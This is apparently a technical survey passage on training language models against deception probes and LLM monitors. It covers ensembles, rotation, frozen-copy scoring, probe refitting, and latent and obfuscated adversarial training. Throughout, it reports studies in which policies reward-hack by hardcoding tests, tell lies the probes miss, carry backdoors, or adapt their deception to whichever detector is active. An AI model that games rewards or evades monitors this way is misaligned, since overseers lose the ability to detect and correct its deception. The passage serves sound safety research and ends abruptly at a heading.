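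Choosing judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. But stronger judges may offer less diversity, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. None of these studies measured deception detectors, and combining probes with LLM monitors might give more diverse errors. Even so, low correlation before training wouldn't guarantee a robust ensemble, since training against one detector can affect others, as Aether's experiment showed.

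### Shared false positives

Detectors can also share false positives, which train the policy to avoid a particular kind of honest answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5.

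Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. The 750 training questions included only twelve such capitals that the model could name. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of these correct answers. On questions that weren't in the training data, the trained models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

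To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied one judge's verdicts and changed only the twelve about former capitals. The trained Llama model refused 5% of the former capitals in the test when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected.

Errors without a pattern did not spread in this way. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted 83 to 85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35 to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, as expected by chance. The model had memorised individual mistakes without learning a general rule.

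For a deception detector, the equivalent danger is that a policy learns to avoid a whole subject because the detectors tend to flag honest answers about it. An any-flag rule increases this danger, since one detector with this bias is enough to cause it. Overall error rates may not reveal the problem. In Yue and Vance's experiment, accuracy and the overall refusal rate were much the same as with equally strict graders that rejected answers at random.

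### Rotation and averaging

Suppose a developer has a fixed pool of k detectors and draws one at random at each step. If D_i(y) is the score that detector i gives to answer y, the expected reward after the penalty is

(1/k) Σ [R(y) − λD_i(y)] = R(y) − λD̄(y),

where D̄(y) is the average score from the whole pool. The draw doesn't depend on the answer, so the expected policy gradient is also the same:

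(1/k) Σ E[(R − λD_i) ∇log π] = E[(R − λD̄) ∇log π].

GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so the equality becomes approximate. The conclusion still holds for shared blind spots, because an answer that every detector misses goes unpenalised whichever detector the developer draws.

Penalties vary from one draw to the next, which makes the updates noisier, but the developer needs to run only one detector per step. The draw also makes it unpredictable which detector will score the next answer. This helps less than it would against someone with only one chance to cheat, because training repeats the draw many times and the policy learns from the average result.

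Rotation protects less well than an any-flag rule when only some detectors catch a lie. The table shows the average reward for cheating with three detectors, using the rewards from Wong and colleagues' coding task, where the penalty was 3 points and an honest attempt was worth about 1.25.

| Detectors that catch the cheat | Rotation | Any-flag rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One | 2.5 | 0.5 |
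| Two | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With rotation and a penalty of this size, cheating is worth less than an honest attempt only if all three detectors catch it.

Rotation extends coverage only when a new detector enters the pool and catches lies that the others miss. Even then, if a fourth detector is the only one to catch some kind of cheat, the policy is penalized only a quarter of the time, so the cheat still earns 2.75 points on average. The developer would have to use the new detector more often or switch to an any-flag rule to make full use of it.

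### When the policy can tell which detector is active

The equivalence with averaging depends on the policy writing the same answers whichever detector is active. A developer could break this condition by accident, for example by always using one detector for medical questions and another for code. The policy could then learn a different way of deceiving for each. Its best achievable reward can only rise, because

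(1/k) Σ max_y [R(y) − λD_i(y)] ≥ max_y [R(y) − λD̄(y)].

On the left, the policy picks the best answer for each detector separately, while on the right it has to pick one answer for all of them.

A policy might have three styles of cheating, each of which fools a different detector and no other. If it doesn't know which detector is active, any of the styles earns it 1.5 points on average. If it knows, it can always choose the style that fools that detector and earn 3.5 points. Rotation then protects no better than a single detector, although an any-flag rule would catch every cheat.

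Rotating detectors slowly can have a similar effect even if the policy's input doesn't reveal which detector is active. If one detector stays active for hundreds of steps, training can adapt the policy to that detector before the next one replaces it. Changing the detector at every step, independently of the prompt, avoids both problems.

### Tests of rotation

No published work appears to test rotation with deception detectors. The nearest experiment with reward models is in *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad et al., 2024), which trained Llama-3-8B with four of them. The model's average accuracy across three reasoning benchmarks was 74.7% when each batch used a randomly chosen reward model, 75.0% when the reward models took turns in a fixed order, and 73.7% when their scores were averaged. The researchers attribute the lower result for averaging to conflicts between the reward models. An algorithm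 that learned which reward model to use for each batch reached 76.3%. These figures measure task performance and don't show whether rotation made the reward models harder to exploit.

The only direct comparison for probes is in an appendix to *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025). Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, on toxic comments and penalised it using ten toxicity probes. The table gives the share of toxic replies after fine-tuning, averaged over four penalty strengths.

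| Use of the ten probes | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 38.75% |
| One at random for each batch | 39.25% |
| Each in turn for a fixed number of batches | 34.75% |

Averaging and random draws gave similar results, as the equivalence predicts. Wehner and Fritz preferred fixed turns because of the lower rate, but each training run contributed only 100 replies, so chance could easily explain a difference of four points. They also didn't measure the probes' accuracy after each of these runs.

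### The toxicity study

In their main experiments, Wehner and Fritz measured the probes' accuracy after training. They started from a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training and had it reply to toxic online comments. A text classifier labelled the replies as toxic or harmless. All the probes read the same layer, but they trained each one on its own set of 500 examples.

In the preference-optimization runs, the original model wrote five replies to each comment. DPO then trained it to prefer the reply with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. The ensemble's score was the average of ten probes, and a comparison run used the text classifier to choose the pairs. As in SOLiD, the probes scored replies only before training, so the pressure on them was indirect.

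In the fine-tuning runs, the model learned to predict the text of toxic comments while minimising

L = L_text + λp(h),

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting text and p(h) is the probability of toxicity that the probe computes from the activations h. The gradient passed through the probe, which puts direct pressure on it. The ten probes took turns.

The researchers kept two probes out of training and fitted two more to the trained model's activations. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC after training.

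| Training | Toxic replies | Trained-on probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimization, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference optimization, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference optimization, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
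| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic replies 22 to 23% of the time. Preference optimization reduced this rate. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised it, and the probes prevented only a small part of the increase.

The evidence for the ensemble comes mainly from preference optimization, where the held-out probes did better after training against ten probes than against one. In fine-tuning, they did slightly worse. Each result comes from a single run, and Wehner and Fritz warn that the results are noisy. They conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when a developer can retrain the probes afterwards.

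Training on the text classifier's scores unexpectedly damaged the probes more than training on the probes' own scores did. Wehner and Fritz suggest, but did not test, that preference optimization with probes encourages the model to preserve the features the probes read, because it needs them to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones.

A high AUROC also doesn't rule out evasion. Wehner and Fritz think fine-tuning lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless replies without changing their ranking much, but they did not report how many toxic replies fell below the old threshold.

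The geometry of the probes suggests why ten may be little harder to evade than one under direct pressure. The average cosine similarity between their weight vectors was 0.25. If all ten vectors had unit length and every pair had exactly that similarity, the smallest change in activations that lowers all ten scores by one unit would have length

√[10 / (1 + 9 × 0.25)] ≈ 1.75,

compared with 1 for a single probe. Wehner and Fritz take the low similarity as a sign that the probes are unlikely to fail together. But probes with different weights can still make the same errors if the activations they read are correlated. These ten also learned from labels that came from a single text classifier, so they could all have inherited its mistakes.

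### How far toxicity stands in for deception

Toxicity is visible in the text, so a classifier can easily label new replies after training. Lies are harder to label, so checking the old probes or fitting new ones would be harder too. Wehner and Fritz describe their experiments as a proof of concept and call for tests on deception. They also can't tell whether preference optimization removed the toxic reasoning or only its expression.

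The incentives also differ, because nothing in the preference-optimization runs rewarded toxicity. The model could satisfy the probes by writing politer replies, whereas a policy that can get more reward by lying or cheating has a reason to keep doing so and evade the detector. The fine-tuning runs are closer to this situation, because predicting toxic comments reduced one part of the loss while the probe's penalty increased the other. In those runs, using ten probes instead of one left the share of toxic replies at 35%.

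## Scoring with a frozen copy of the model and retraining probes

An ensemble of probes doesn't protect against a change that affects all of them. The ten probes in the toxicity study all use activations from the same layer of the model being trained, and training can change how that layer encodes a concept. A developer can avoid this problem by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose encoding stays fixed, or try to repair it by refitting the probes to the trained model.

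### How representation drift misleads a probe

A probe's weights reflect how the model encoded deception when the researcher fitted the probe. Further training changes the model's weights but not the probe's, so the probe can become less accurate even if that training never penalises its score.

Suppose that the average activations of deceptive and honest answers lie a distance L apart, and that individual answers scatter around these averages with standard deviation σ in every direction. The best linear probe points along the line between the two averages and has d′ = L/σ. If training rotates that line by an angle φ, the old probe measures only part of the distance:

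d′(old probe) = (L/σ)·cos φ.

With L/σ = 4 and φ = 60°, the old probe's d′ falls from 4 to 2, and its TPR at a 1% FPR drops from 95% to 37%. Moving the threshold can't recover the loss, but a new probe would still catch 95% at the same FPR. If training instead shifts all activations by the same vector, a new threshold is enough.

The encoding moves further on some tasks than on others. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded correct solutions. A correctness probe fitted before reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.953 on the trained model, compared with 0.982 for a probe fitted afterwards. The old probe's AUROC was higher than on the original model, where it was about 0.91, because training had made right and wrong solutions easier to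 tell apart.

Taufeeque and colleagues found much more drift on a coding task that rewarded hardcoding, even when the reward included no detector. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The models also endorsed hardcoding in 45–65% of responses, up from 10–40%. They may therefore have come to encode hardcoding as honest, which would leave little deception for a probe to detect.

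### Scoring the text on a frozen copy

A developer can score answers on a frozen copy of the model, which is saved before reinforcement learning and never updated. The policy writes an answer, the copy processes the prompt and the answer, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Aether used this setup for its probes.

Let h_θ(y) be the activations that a model with weights θ computes for answer y, and let θ₀ be the original weights. The two ways of scoring are

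policy's own activations: D(y, θ) = w·h_θ(y) + b

frozen copy: D(y) = w·h_θ₀(y) + b.

The policy's current weights don't appear in the second formula, so two policies that produce the same answers with the same probabilities get the same average reward, however much their activations differ. Ordinary reinforcement learning sends no gradient through the probe even without freezing, so the practical benefit of freezing is that drift in the policy's activations can no longer lower the score as a side effect of training.

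The policy can still lower the score by changing its wording. It may write honest answers or deceptive ones that the probe misses, as it might with an LLM monitor. In one of Yeung and Ramaswamy's runs, a probe on a separate copy of the model supplied the only reward, and the probe's score rose to 0.99 while the policy's accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. However, they replaced the copy with the latest version of the policy each round, so drift could have contributed.

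Freezing also removes part of the reason for using a probe. A probe on the policy might reveal knowledge that the policy conceals, but the copy has only the text and the original model's knowledge. For example, the Liars' Bench model that learned a user's gender denies knowing it, and a copy saved before it learned the gender has no information that contradicts the denial. The copy also has no information about a loophole that the policy discovers during training, unless the text reveals it. If training makes the policy much more capable, the copy may also fail to represent what is wrong with a sophisticated answer.

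### Rewarding factual corrections

Goodfire, an interpretability company, used frozen-copy scoring to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on questions that call for long, factual answers in fields such as medicine, law and history.

The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract about five million claims from Gemma's answers and check them with web search. Gemini found 23% of the claims unsupported. They used these labels to train probes that locate claims and flag the doubtful ones. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives a prompt about each flagged claim and can keep, correct or retract it. Two more probes, applied to the frozen copy as it processes the reply, estimate the probability that a correction or retraction resolves the error. This estimate makes up most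 of the reward. Scoring the first 300 training steps this way cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

#### Limits on exploiting the probes

The researchers also kept the probes small. They argue that a large reward model can fit a limited dataset in many ways and may then generalise badly, while a small probe can fit it in fewer ways and can reuse features the model already has. The reward probes still use attention to combine information from many tokens and are more complex than a linear classifier.

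The frozen Gemma also judged whether each reply was readable and specific. An unreadable reply earned −0.2 and a vague one earned 0, whatever the probe's score. The paper's main text describes the reward as the product of these judgements and the probe's score, so a zero on any of them makes the reward zero.

When a probe's score is multiplied by other scores, the protection this adds depends on what those scores measure. Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied their probe's score by the result of an exact answer checker, which limited the reward for a wrong answer to 0.1. Accuracy stayed at 61%, close to the 58% with the checker alone. Goodfire's additional scores do not measure truth, so a false correction that is readable and specific can still get a high reward if the probe misses the error.

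#### What the 58% includes

Hallucinations fell by 58% when the trained model ran together with the probes. The probes flag claims as the model writes. For each flagged claim, the model generates 32 possible replies, and the system uses the probes to choose one and insert it into the answer. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model's own improvement, 35 from fewer hallucinations in text written after an inserted correction, and 13 from the corrections themselves.

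The original model, with the same detection probes and a single inserted reply per claim, already reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so more than half of the total reduction is possible without reinforcement learning. The trained model's unaided answers improved by 10% on the researchers' measure. The average stayed at about 63 checkable claims per answer, so this improvement didn't come from saying less.

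Gemini, rather than the probes, counted the remaining hallucinations. This is good evidence that training improved the answers rather than just lowering the probes' estimates of error. But Gemini had also supplied the training labels, so the evaluation could miss errors that both sets of labels share. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

#### Whether the probes survived

The detection probes kept working on the trained model's own activations. They caught 62% of hallucinations in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's, when no corrections were inserted. Training had used the probes' scores to select claims, but not as rewards.

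To test the reward probes, Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 replies, first with activations from the frozen copy and then with activations from the trained model. In each of three training runs, the choice of activations changed the share of flagged errors that the chosen replies fixed, and the share they properly retracted, by less than one percentage point. Drift therefore had little effect on this use of the probes.

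Goodfire writes in *Features as Rewards*, its web article about the paper, that changing behaviour proved "far easier than changing representations". The experiment doesn't test that comparison, because the policy could not earn reward by changing its representations. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point", and the paper acknowledges that further optimization might lead to evasion.

The paper's detailed results also suggest that the reward probes became less useful for choosing between replies. Before training, the model fixed or properly retracted 17% of flagged errors with a single reply, and 31% when the probes were used to choose from 32 replies. After training, the figures were 52% and 55%. The trained model's 32 replies may have been more alike, leaving less to choose between, or training may have corrected the errors the probes could recognise and left the ones they couldn't.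 The averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

After training, the model also almost never kept a true claim that a probe had wrongly flagged, whereas the original model kept such claims 29 to 43% of the time. The reward encouraged this change because keeping a claim always earned zero. Roughly one flag in eight was a false alarm, and the researchers count the resulting changes as new errors when they calculate the 58%. In training against deception, a similar reward could teach an honest model to confess to lies it had not told.

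#### Why hallucination is a mild test

The policy could retract a claim just by identifying it and admitting uncertainty. Nothing in the reward favoured keeping a false claim. After 60 of the 360 training steps, the policy properly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes had detected, up from 13% at the start.

A policy that can cheat on a coding test has a competing source of reward, especially on problems it cannot solve honestly. Aether's experiment is closer to that situation, and training against a probe on a frozen copy made its LLM monitors considerably less effective. Goodfire's result supports using probes where honesty is easy to learn, but provides little evidence about how frozen-copy scoring performs when deception is rewarded.

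Goodfire also has a commercial interest in this kind of training. Its *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico, a platform for training and debugging models with Goodfire's methods. Enterprise customers pay $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer.

### Refitting probes to the trained model

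Refitting means fitting a new probe to the trained model's activations. Unlike frozen-copy scoring, this measures what the trained model represents. It can work only if a linear classifier can still separate deceptive from honest answers in the new activations, and if the developer has suitable labels.

To retrain the probe, the developer can reuse the original labelled examples or label new answers from the trained policy. Reusing the original examples takes little work and corrects for changes in how the model encodes them, but covering kinds of deception that appeared during the policy's training requires new labels. Those labels can't come from the old probe, because every lie it missed would be labelled honest in the new training set.

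Taufeeque and colleagues' coding experiment shows why the choice of training examples matters. General deception probes, trained on examples unrelated to the task, failed on the trained models whether the researchers fitted them before or after reinforcement learning. A new probe trained on examples of hardcoding from the task itself reached an AUROC of 1.00, so the information was still linearly readable. However, the new probe's labels covered only one kind of cheating, so it may not detect deception in general.

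#### The check on SOLiD

Hollinsworth and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how many of their policies' lies went undetected. To check whether drift had distorted these measurements, they trained and evaluated new probes on the policies' activations, leaving the rest of the probe training unchanged. They did this for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using three random seeds at each target TPR.

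The new probes gave the same rates of undetected deception, within the variation between seeds. Scoring with the original model therefore hadn't biased SOLiD's results in either direction. An outdated probe also doesn't explain the undetected lies, since a new one missed about as many.

Little in their training would have pushed these policies to drift in a way that misleads the probe. SOLiD didn't use the probe during reinforcement learning, and a KL penalty held the policies close to the reference model. A small KL divergence limits changes in the model's outputs but doesn't guarantee stable activations. The result might not hold after longer training with the probe's score in the reward. In the toxicity study, retrained probes did slightly better than held-out ones after fine-tuning through a probe, but not after preference optimization.

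#### Where the labels come from

Refitting a probe requires both honest and deceptive answers from the policy. Deceptive answers are hard to collect if the policy rarely lies, and instructing it to lie may produce the wrong kind of lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes were much worse at recognising uninstructed lies than instructed ones. For each set of training data, the table shows the share of uninstructed lies that the probe scored above the truthful answer to the same question.

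| Probe's training data | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original DolusChat text | 54% | 53% |
| The model's own answers | 61% | 72% |

Using the model's own answers, in which most of the lies were instructed, narrowed the gap but did not close it. These figures were measured on models before SOLiD training, so drift cannot explain the gap. Refitting the probes on more instructed lies would probably leave much of it.

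If the developer puts a retrained probe's score back into the reward, the policy can learn to evade that probe too. Taufeeque and colleagues found that refitting probes periodically during training made little difference to how often policies became honest. A developer could instead compute the training reward with a frozen copy of the model and its probe, then refit a probe on the finished policy for a separate audit. If the new probe detects known lies that the frozen copy's probe misses, the policy's activations contain information that the frozen copy's probe did not recover from the text.

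## Adversarial and latent adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to prepare for changes to the model in advance, whereas refitting a probe corrects for changes that have already happened. The developer uses a search to find the worst case it can within some limit, then trains the detector or the model to handle that case. Three methods with similar names do this, but they protect different things.

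| Method | Weights that change | What should survive the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of a detector | The detector's | The detector's verdict |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | The policy's | The policy's good behaviour |
| Obfuscated adversarial training (OAT) | The policy's | The verdict of a fixed detector |

### The three objectives

Each method solves a min-max problem, in which an inner search maximises a loss and an outer training step minimises it. Let h_θ(x, a) be the activations that a model with weights θ computes for input x under attack a, where a comes from a set A of allowed attacks. Let D_φ be a detector with weights φ, let c be the correct label, and let ℓ be a loss that is high when the detector's verdict is wrong. Two of the objectives are then

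detector: min_φ Σ max_{a∈A} ℓ(D_φ(h_θ(x, a)), c)

OAT: min_θ Σ max_{a∈A} ℓ(D_φ(h_θ(x, a)), c).

The two methods differ only in which weights they minimize over. Adversarial training of a detector updates only the detector's weights φ, while OAT updates only the model's weights.

Latent adversarial training involves no detector. Split the model at some layer into a first part f_θ, which turns the input into activations, and a second part g_θ, which turns the activations into an output. The objective is

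LAT: min_θ Σ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), y),

where δ is a perturbation added to the activations, ε is its maximum length, y is the desired response, and L is high when the model gives y a low probability.

### Retraining a detector on its misses

The obvious way to harden a detector is to collect deceptive answers it missed, label them and train it again. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024) tested this approach on probes for harmful requests. After 70 rounds of retraining, the probes detected all the earlier attacks, but new ones still evaded them. The paper concludes that there are many activations a probe will classify as harmless, but leaves open whether much longer training might exhaust them and produce a robust probe.

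A milder version of adversarial training adds variety to the training data without searching for the worst case. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* applied this to deception probes on Gemma 3. When the 27-billion-parameter model wrote in unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English or slang, the AUROC of an ordinary probe fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485, which is no better than guessing. A probe trained with examples of four styles had an AUROC of 0.983 on four styles that were not in its training data.

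Most of that recovery came from reading a different layer. At the layer used for the augmented probe, a probe trained without any extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four unseen styles. The extra styles therefore account for about 0.06 of the improvement. The augmented probe still scored lowest on sarcasm, at 0.932.

It is also doubtful that these probes detect lying. In 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model was told to lie but answered correctly anyway. The ordinary probe scored these examples as high as real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both on the two models tested. It seems to recognise the instruction to lie, so adding styles may have produced a more robust detector of that instruction.

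### Updating the probe and the policy together

Retraining a detector on a fixed model leaves open what happens when the model changes too. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested a procedure in which the probe and the policy take turns. At each step, the policy writes answers and the probes score every token. The policy's loss is

L = average over tokens of Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k) + β·KL,

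where z_k is the raw score of probe k, positive for dishonest text. The first term reaches zero once every probe scores every token at −1 or below. The KL term keeps the policy's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model. The gradient passes through the probes, so this is direct pressure. After each update to the policy, the probes train for a few more steps on the new activations.

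The method failed when the probes were frozen. In experiments on harmful requests, the probe loss went to zero, but the model's answers stayed harmful. They averaged above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 for how much an answer helps with a harmful request. Updating the probes reduced harmfulness substantially, although the models hardly ever refused outright. They often reinterpreted the request as harmless or wrote broken text instead.

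The results for deception were clearer. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, with probes fitted to examples of instructed lying from Liars' Bench. They then measured how often it stayed honest on 100 MASK prompts that pressured it to contradict its beliefs.

| Probes used in training, continuously updated | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
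| Sixteen non-linear probes | 0.70 |
| Several linear probes | 0.75 |

General abilities stayed close to those of the original model, and the honest answers remained coherent. With 100 prompts, each honesty score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the ranking of the three kinds of detector is uncertain. The researchers picked the version of each model with the highest MASK honesty among those that kept their general abilities, which probably overstates the gains somewhat.

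New linear probes fitted to the trained models reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on instructed lies, about the same as on the original model. This is good evidence that the training did not erase the difference between honest and dishonest text from the activations. But the test examples came from the same collection as the probes' training data, so these results don't show whether a probe would catch the lies that the trained model still tells on MASK.

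Retraining also never included the lies that the probes had missed. Each update reused the original labelled texts, with activations recomputed from the current model, so it could correct for representation drift but not cover new kinds of lies.

This training also did not reward lying. The probes supplied the only signal about behaviour, so becoming honest did not reduce the policy's reward. Taufeeque and colleagues, who rewarded their policies for hardcoding, found that refitting probes during training made little difference. The competing reward for cheating is a plausible reason for the different outcomes, though the experiments differ in several other ways, including the direct gradient through the probes. The researchers leave robustness under stronger optimization as an open question.

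### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training targets the policy's behaviour and uses no detector. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used it against failures that developers cannot find by testing inputs, because the inputs that cause them are too rare or strange for a search to find. A small change to the model's activations may produce the same internal state without the input.

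1. The model processes a training example up to the chosen layer, which gives the activations f_θ(x).
2. With the weights held fixed, the search repeatedly adjusts δ in the direction that makes the desired response y less likely. Whenever δ grows longer than ε, the search shrinks it back to length ε.
3. With δ held fixed, the developer updates the weights so that the model produces y in spite of the perturbation.
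4. The next batch of examples gets new perturbations, computed for the updated model.

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations only during training, and only to make training harder than deployment. Nobody expects a real attacker to modify the activations directly, and some of the perturbed states could never arise from any input.

#### How large a perturbation

The value of ε matters, but there is no principled way to choose it. In image classifiers, ε has a natural meaning because it limits how much each pixel can change. Neurons inside a network have different ranges, so the same change may be trivial for one and extreme for another. Casper and colleagues tried measuring distance relative to each neuron's range and found no clear difference. They trained with several values of ε and clipped the perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch, which keeps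 the search out of states the model would never reach.

#### What the first version achieved

To test LAT, the researchers implanted backdoors in three kinds of model, then trained the models further on clean data. (A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.) They compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the input or the word embeddings, and with random perturbations of the activations.

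For an image classifier, latent adversarial training (LAT) gave the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Measured by the area under the trade-off curve, its gains were 68% greater than those of ordinary adversarial training for unfamiliar attacks and one kind of backdoor, but only 1.5% greater for another kind of backdoor. For a text classifier, its advantage was about 1%.

Results for text generation with Llama-2-7B-chat were mixed. LAT removed the same backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training when the clean data came from one dataset, and worse when they came from another. With some settings, training on clean data entrenched the backdoor, whichever of the three methods was used. Trying to remove hidden deception this way is therefore risky, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the training weakened the behaviour or strengthened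 it.

### Steering towards a particular failure

In the original version, the search pushes the model away from good responses in any direction. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a target instead. Each example includes an undesirable response ỹ as well as the desired one, and the search solves

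min_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), ỹ),

which makes the undesirable response as likely as possible. The weights then change to favour y under that perturbation, as before. The researchers perturbed four layers spread evenly through the model, each with its own limit ε, and only at the positions of the prompt. They chose the limits by trying a range of values.

They tested targeted LAT on three problems.

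**Jailbreaks** are attempts to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. On Llama-3-8B, the most successful of six kinds of attack worked 49% of the time on the original model, 14% after ordinary refusal training and 7% after training that combined LAT with perturbations of the word embeddings. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 64% to 61%. On Llama-2-7B, where the researchers tested the embedding perturbations separately, adding LAT gave the best average robustness. It also needed about 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, a strong competing method.

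Five models had backdoors that made them write harmful text in response to a secret keyword. The researchers trained them with DPO, with and without LAT, and scored their answers with a reward model that measures safety. With the keyword present, one model's average score rose from −10.1 to −4.3 with DPO alone, and to 2.5 with LAT added. In the least successful case, DPO with LAT raised the score from −4.6 to 0.0, while DPO alone barely changed it. The researchers did not use the keyword in training, but they knew roughly what kind of behaviour it triggered.

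Latent adversarial training (LAT) helped several methods for making a model forget dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but the forgetting was fragile with or without it. Retraining a model on two examples for up to 20 steps recovered an average of 75% of the lost performance with the standard methods and 60% with LAT.

The backdoor result is the most relevant to deception, because a backdoored model behaves well until it encounters a trigger, much as a deceptive model might behave well until it predicts that cheating will go undetected. Sheshadri and colleagues say that their results support, but don't yet confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind a bad behaviour. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

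### What would have to carry over to deception

These experiments improved the models' behavior but did not make any deception detector more accurate or harder to evade. A developer could adapt targeted LAT to deception by using an honest answer as y and a lie as ỹ, and then train the hardened policy against a detector. This would help only if several conditions held.

The developer would need the right kind of lies, since a model hardened against instructed lies might still tell uninstructed ones. The perturbations would also have to produce internal states similar to those reinforcement learning later creates. The state produced by a perturbation that makes the model answer a trivia question falsely may have little in common with the state of a model that has learned to tamper with tests.

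The detector would have to work on the hardened model. Latent adversarial training may change what the activations encode, so the developer would need to retest a probe and probably refit it.

Finally, the hardening would have to survive reinforcement learning, where lies can receive more reward than honest answers. Even if it did at first, it would help mainly by lowering the starting rate of deception. With the KL penalty from the earlier example (β = 0.1), the optimal policy gives honest answers more often than undetected lies only if undetected lies make up less than about one in 22,000 of the reference model's answers. A policy that told undetected lies at that rate would still produce about five in the 102,400 answers of a coding run by Wong and colleagues.

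A lower starting rate could still matter a great deal in practice, since training cannot reinforce lies that the policy never samples. But it would prevent deception only until the policy sampled a lie.

### Training the model to stay readable

In obfuscated adversarial training, which Bailey and colleagues introduced, the developer trains a probe to recognise harmful activations and freezes it. The developer then searches for attacks that produce harmful behaviour while hiding it from the probe, and updates the model's weights so that the same probe recognises the activations despite the attack. The search is then repeated on the updated model.

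The method trains the model to keep its deception detectable by the probe. This is meant to increase the amount of optimization needed to fool the probe, though enough optimization might still succeed.

#### A deception version without attacks

*Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a write-up of a small independent project, tried a simpler form of this idea on lies. Its author trained a deception probe on Llama 3.1 8B with role-play scenarios and then fine-tuned the model to minimise

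L = probe's loss + β·KL,

so that its lies in those scenarios would be easier for the probe to spot. The KL term was essential, because without it the model soon stopped writing coherent text. There was no search for attacks, so the experiment covers only the outer half of OAT.

The probe became better at detecting lies in role-play examples not used in training, but worse at detecting deception elicited in other ways. Halving the capacity of the adapter (a small set of added weights) reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The author offered odds of five to one that the model had learned to signal something unrelated that accompanied deception throughout the role-play data. This is only a guess, because the experiment used one model and one main training set. But it points to a risk for OAT as well, that a model may learn to produce the probe's signal only in situations like those in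 training.

#### The September 2026 case study

A September 2026 case study examined the internals of two models trained with OAT, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, using probes that detected harmful content rather than deception. In both models, the training had added a signal that closely matched the one the probes detect. The main direction in which the adapters changed the models' activations had a cosine similarity with the probe's direction of about 0.6 in the 1B model and nearly 0.8 in the 3B model.

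Strong enough optimization still suppressed the signal. At the highest level tested, the models' answers averaged 0.81 on StrongREJECT, and the probes flagged none of the 60 cases for either model. With a sample of that size, the true detection rate could be as high as about 5%.

The two models failed differently. In the smaller one, the adapter still responded in the right direction, but its response was tiny compared with the total change in activations. In the larger one, the response itself shrank by about two thirds. A close match between the installed signal and the probe therefore does not prove robustness, because the signal also has to stay active when something works against it. The smaller model's response grew on disturbed harmless requests too, which suggests that it partly reacts to disturbance and could cause false positives.

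The study examined only one trained adapter per model size, so it is unclear whether another training run would have turned out the same. It also had no matched models trained without OAT. The results therefore show that these two models could withstand only limited optimization, but not how far OAT had raised that limit.

In deception detection, OAT can also conflict with reinforcement learning. OAT trains the policy to keep the signal that the probe detects, but if the developer then penalises the policy whenever the probe flags an answer, reinforcement learning rewards it for deceiving without that signal.

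### Why a bounded guarantee doesn't bound training

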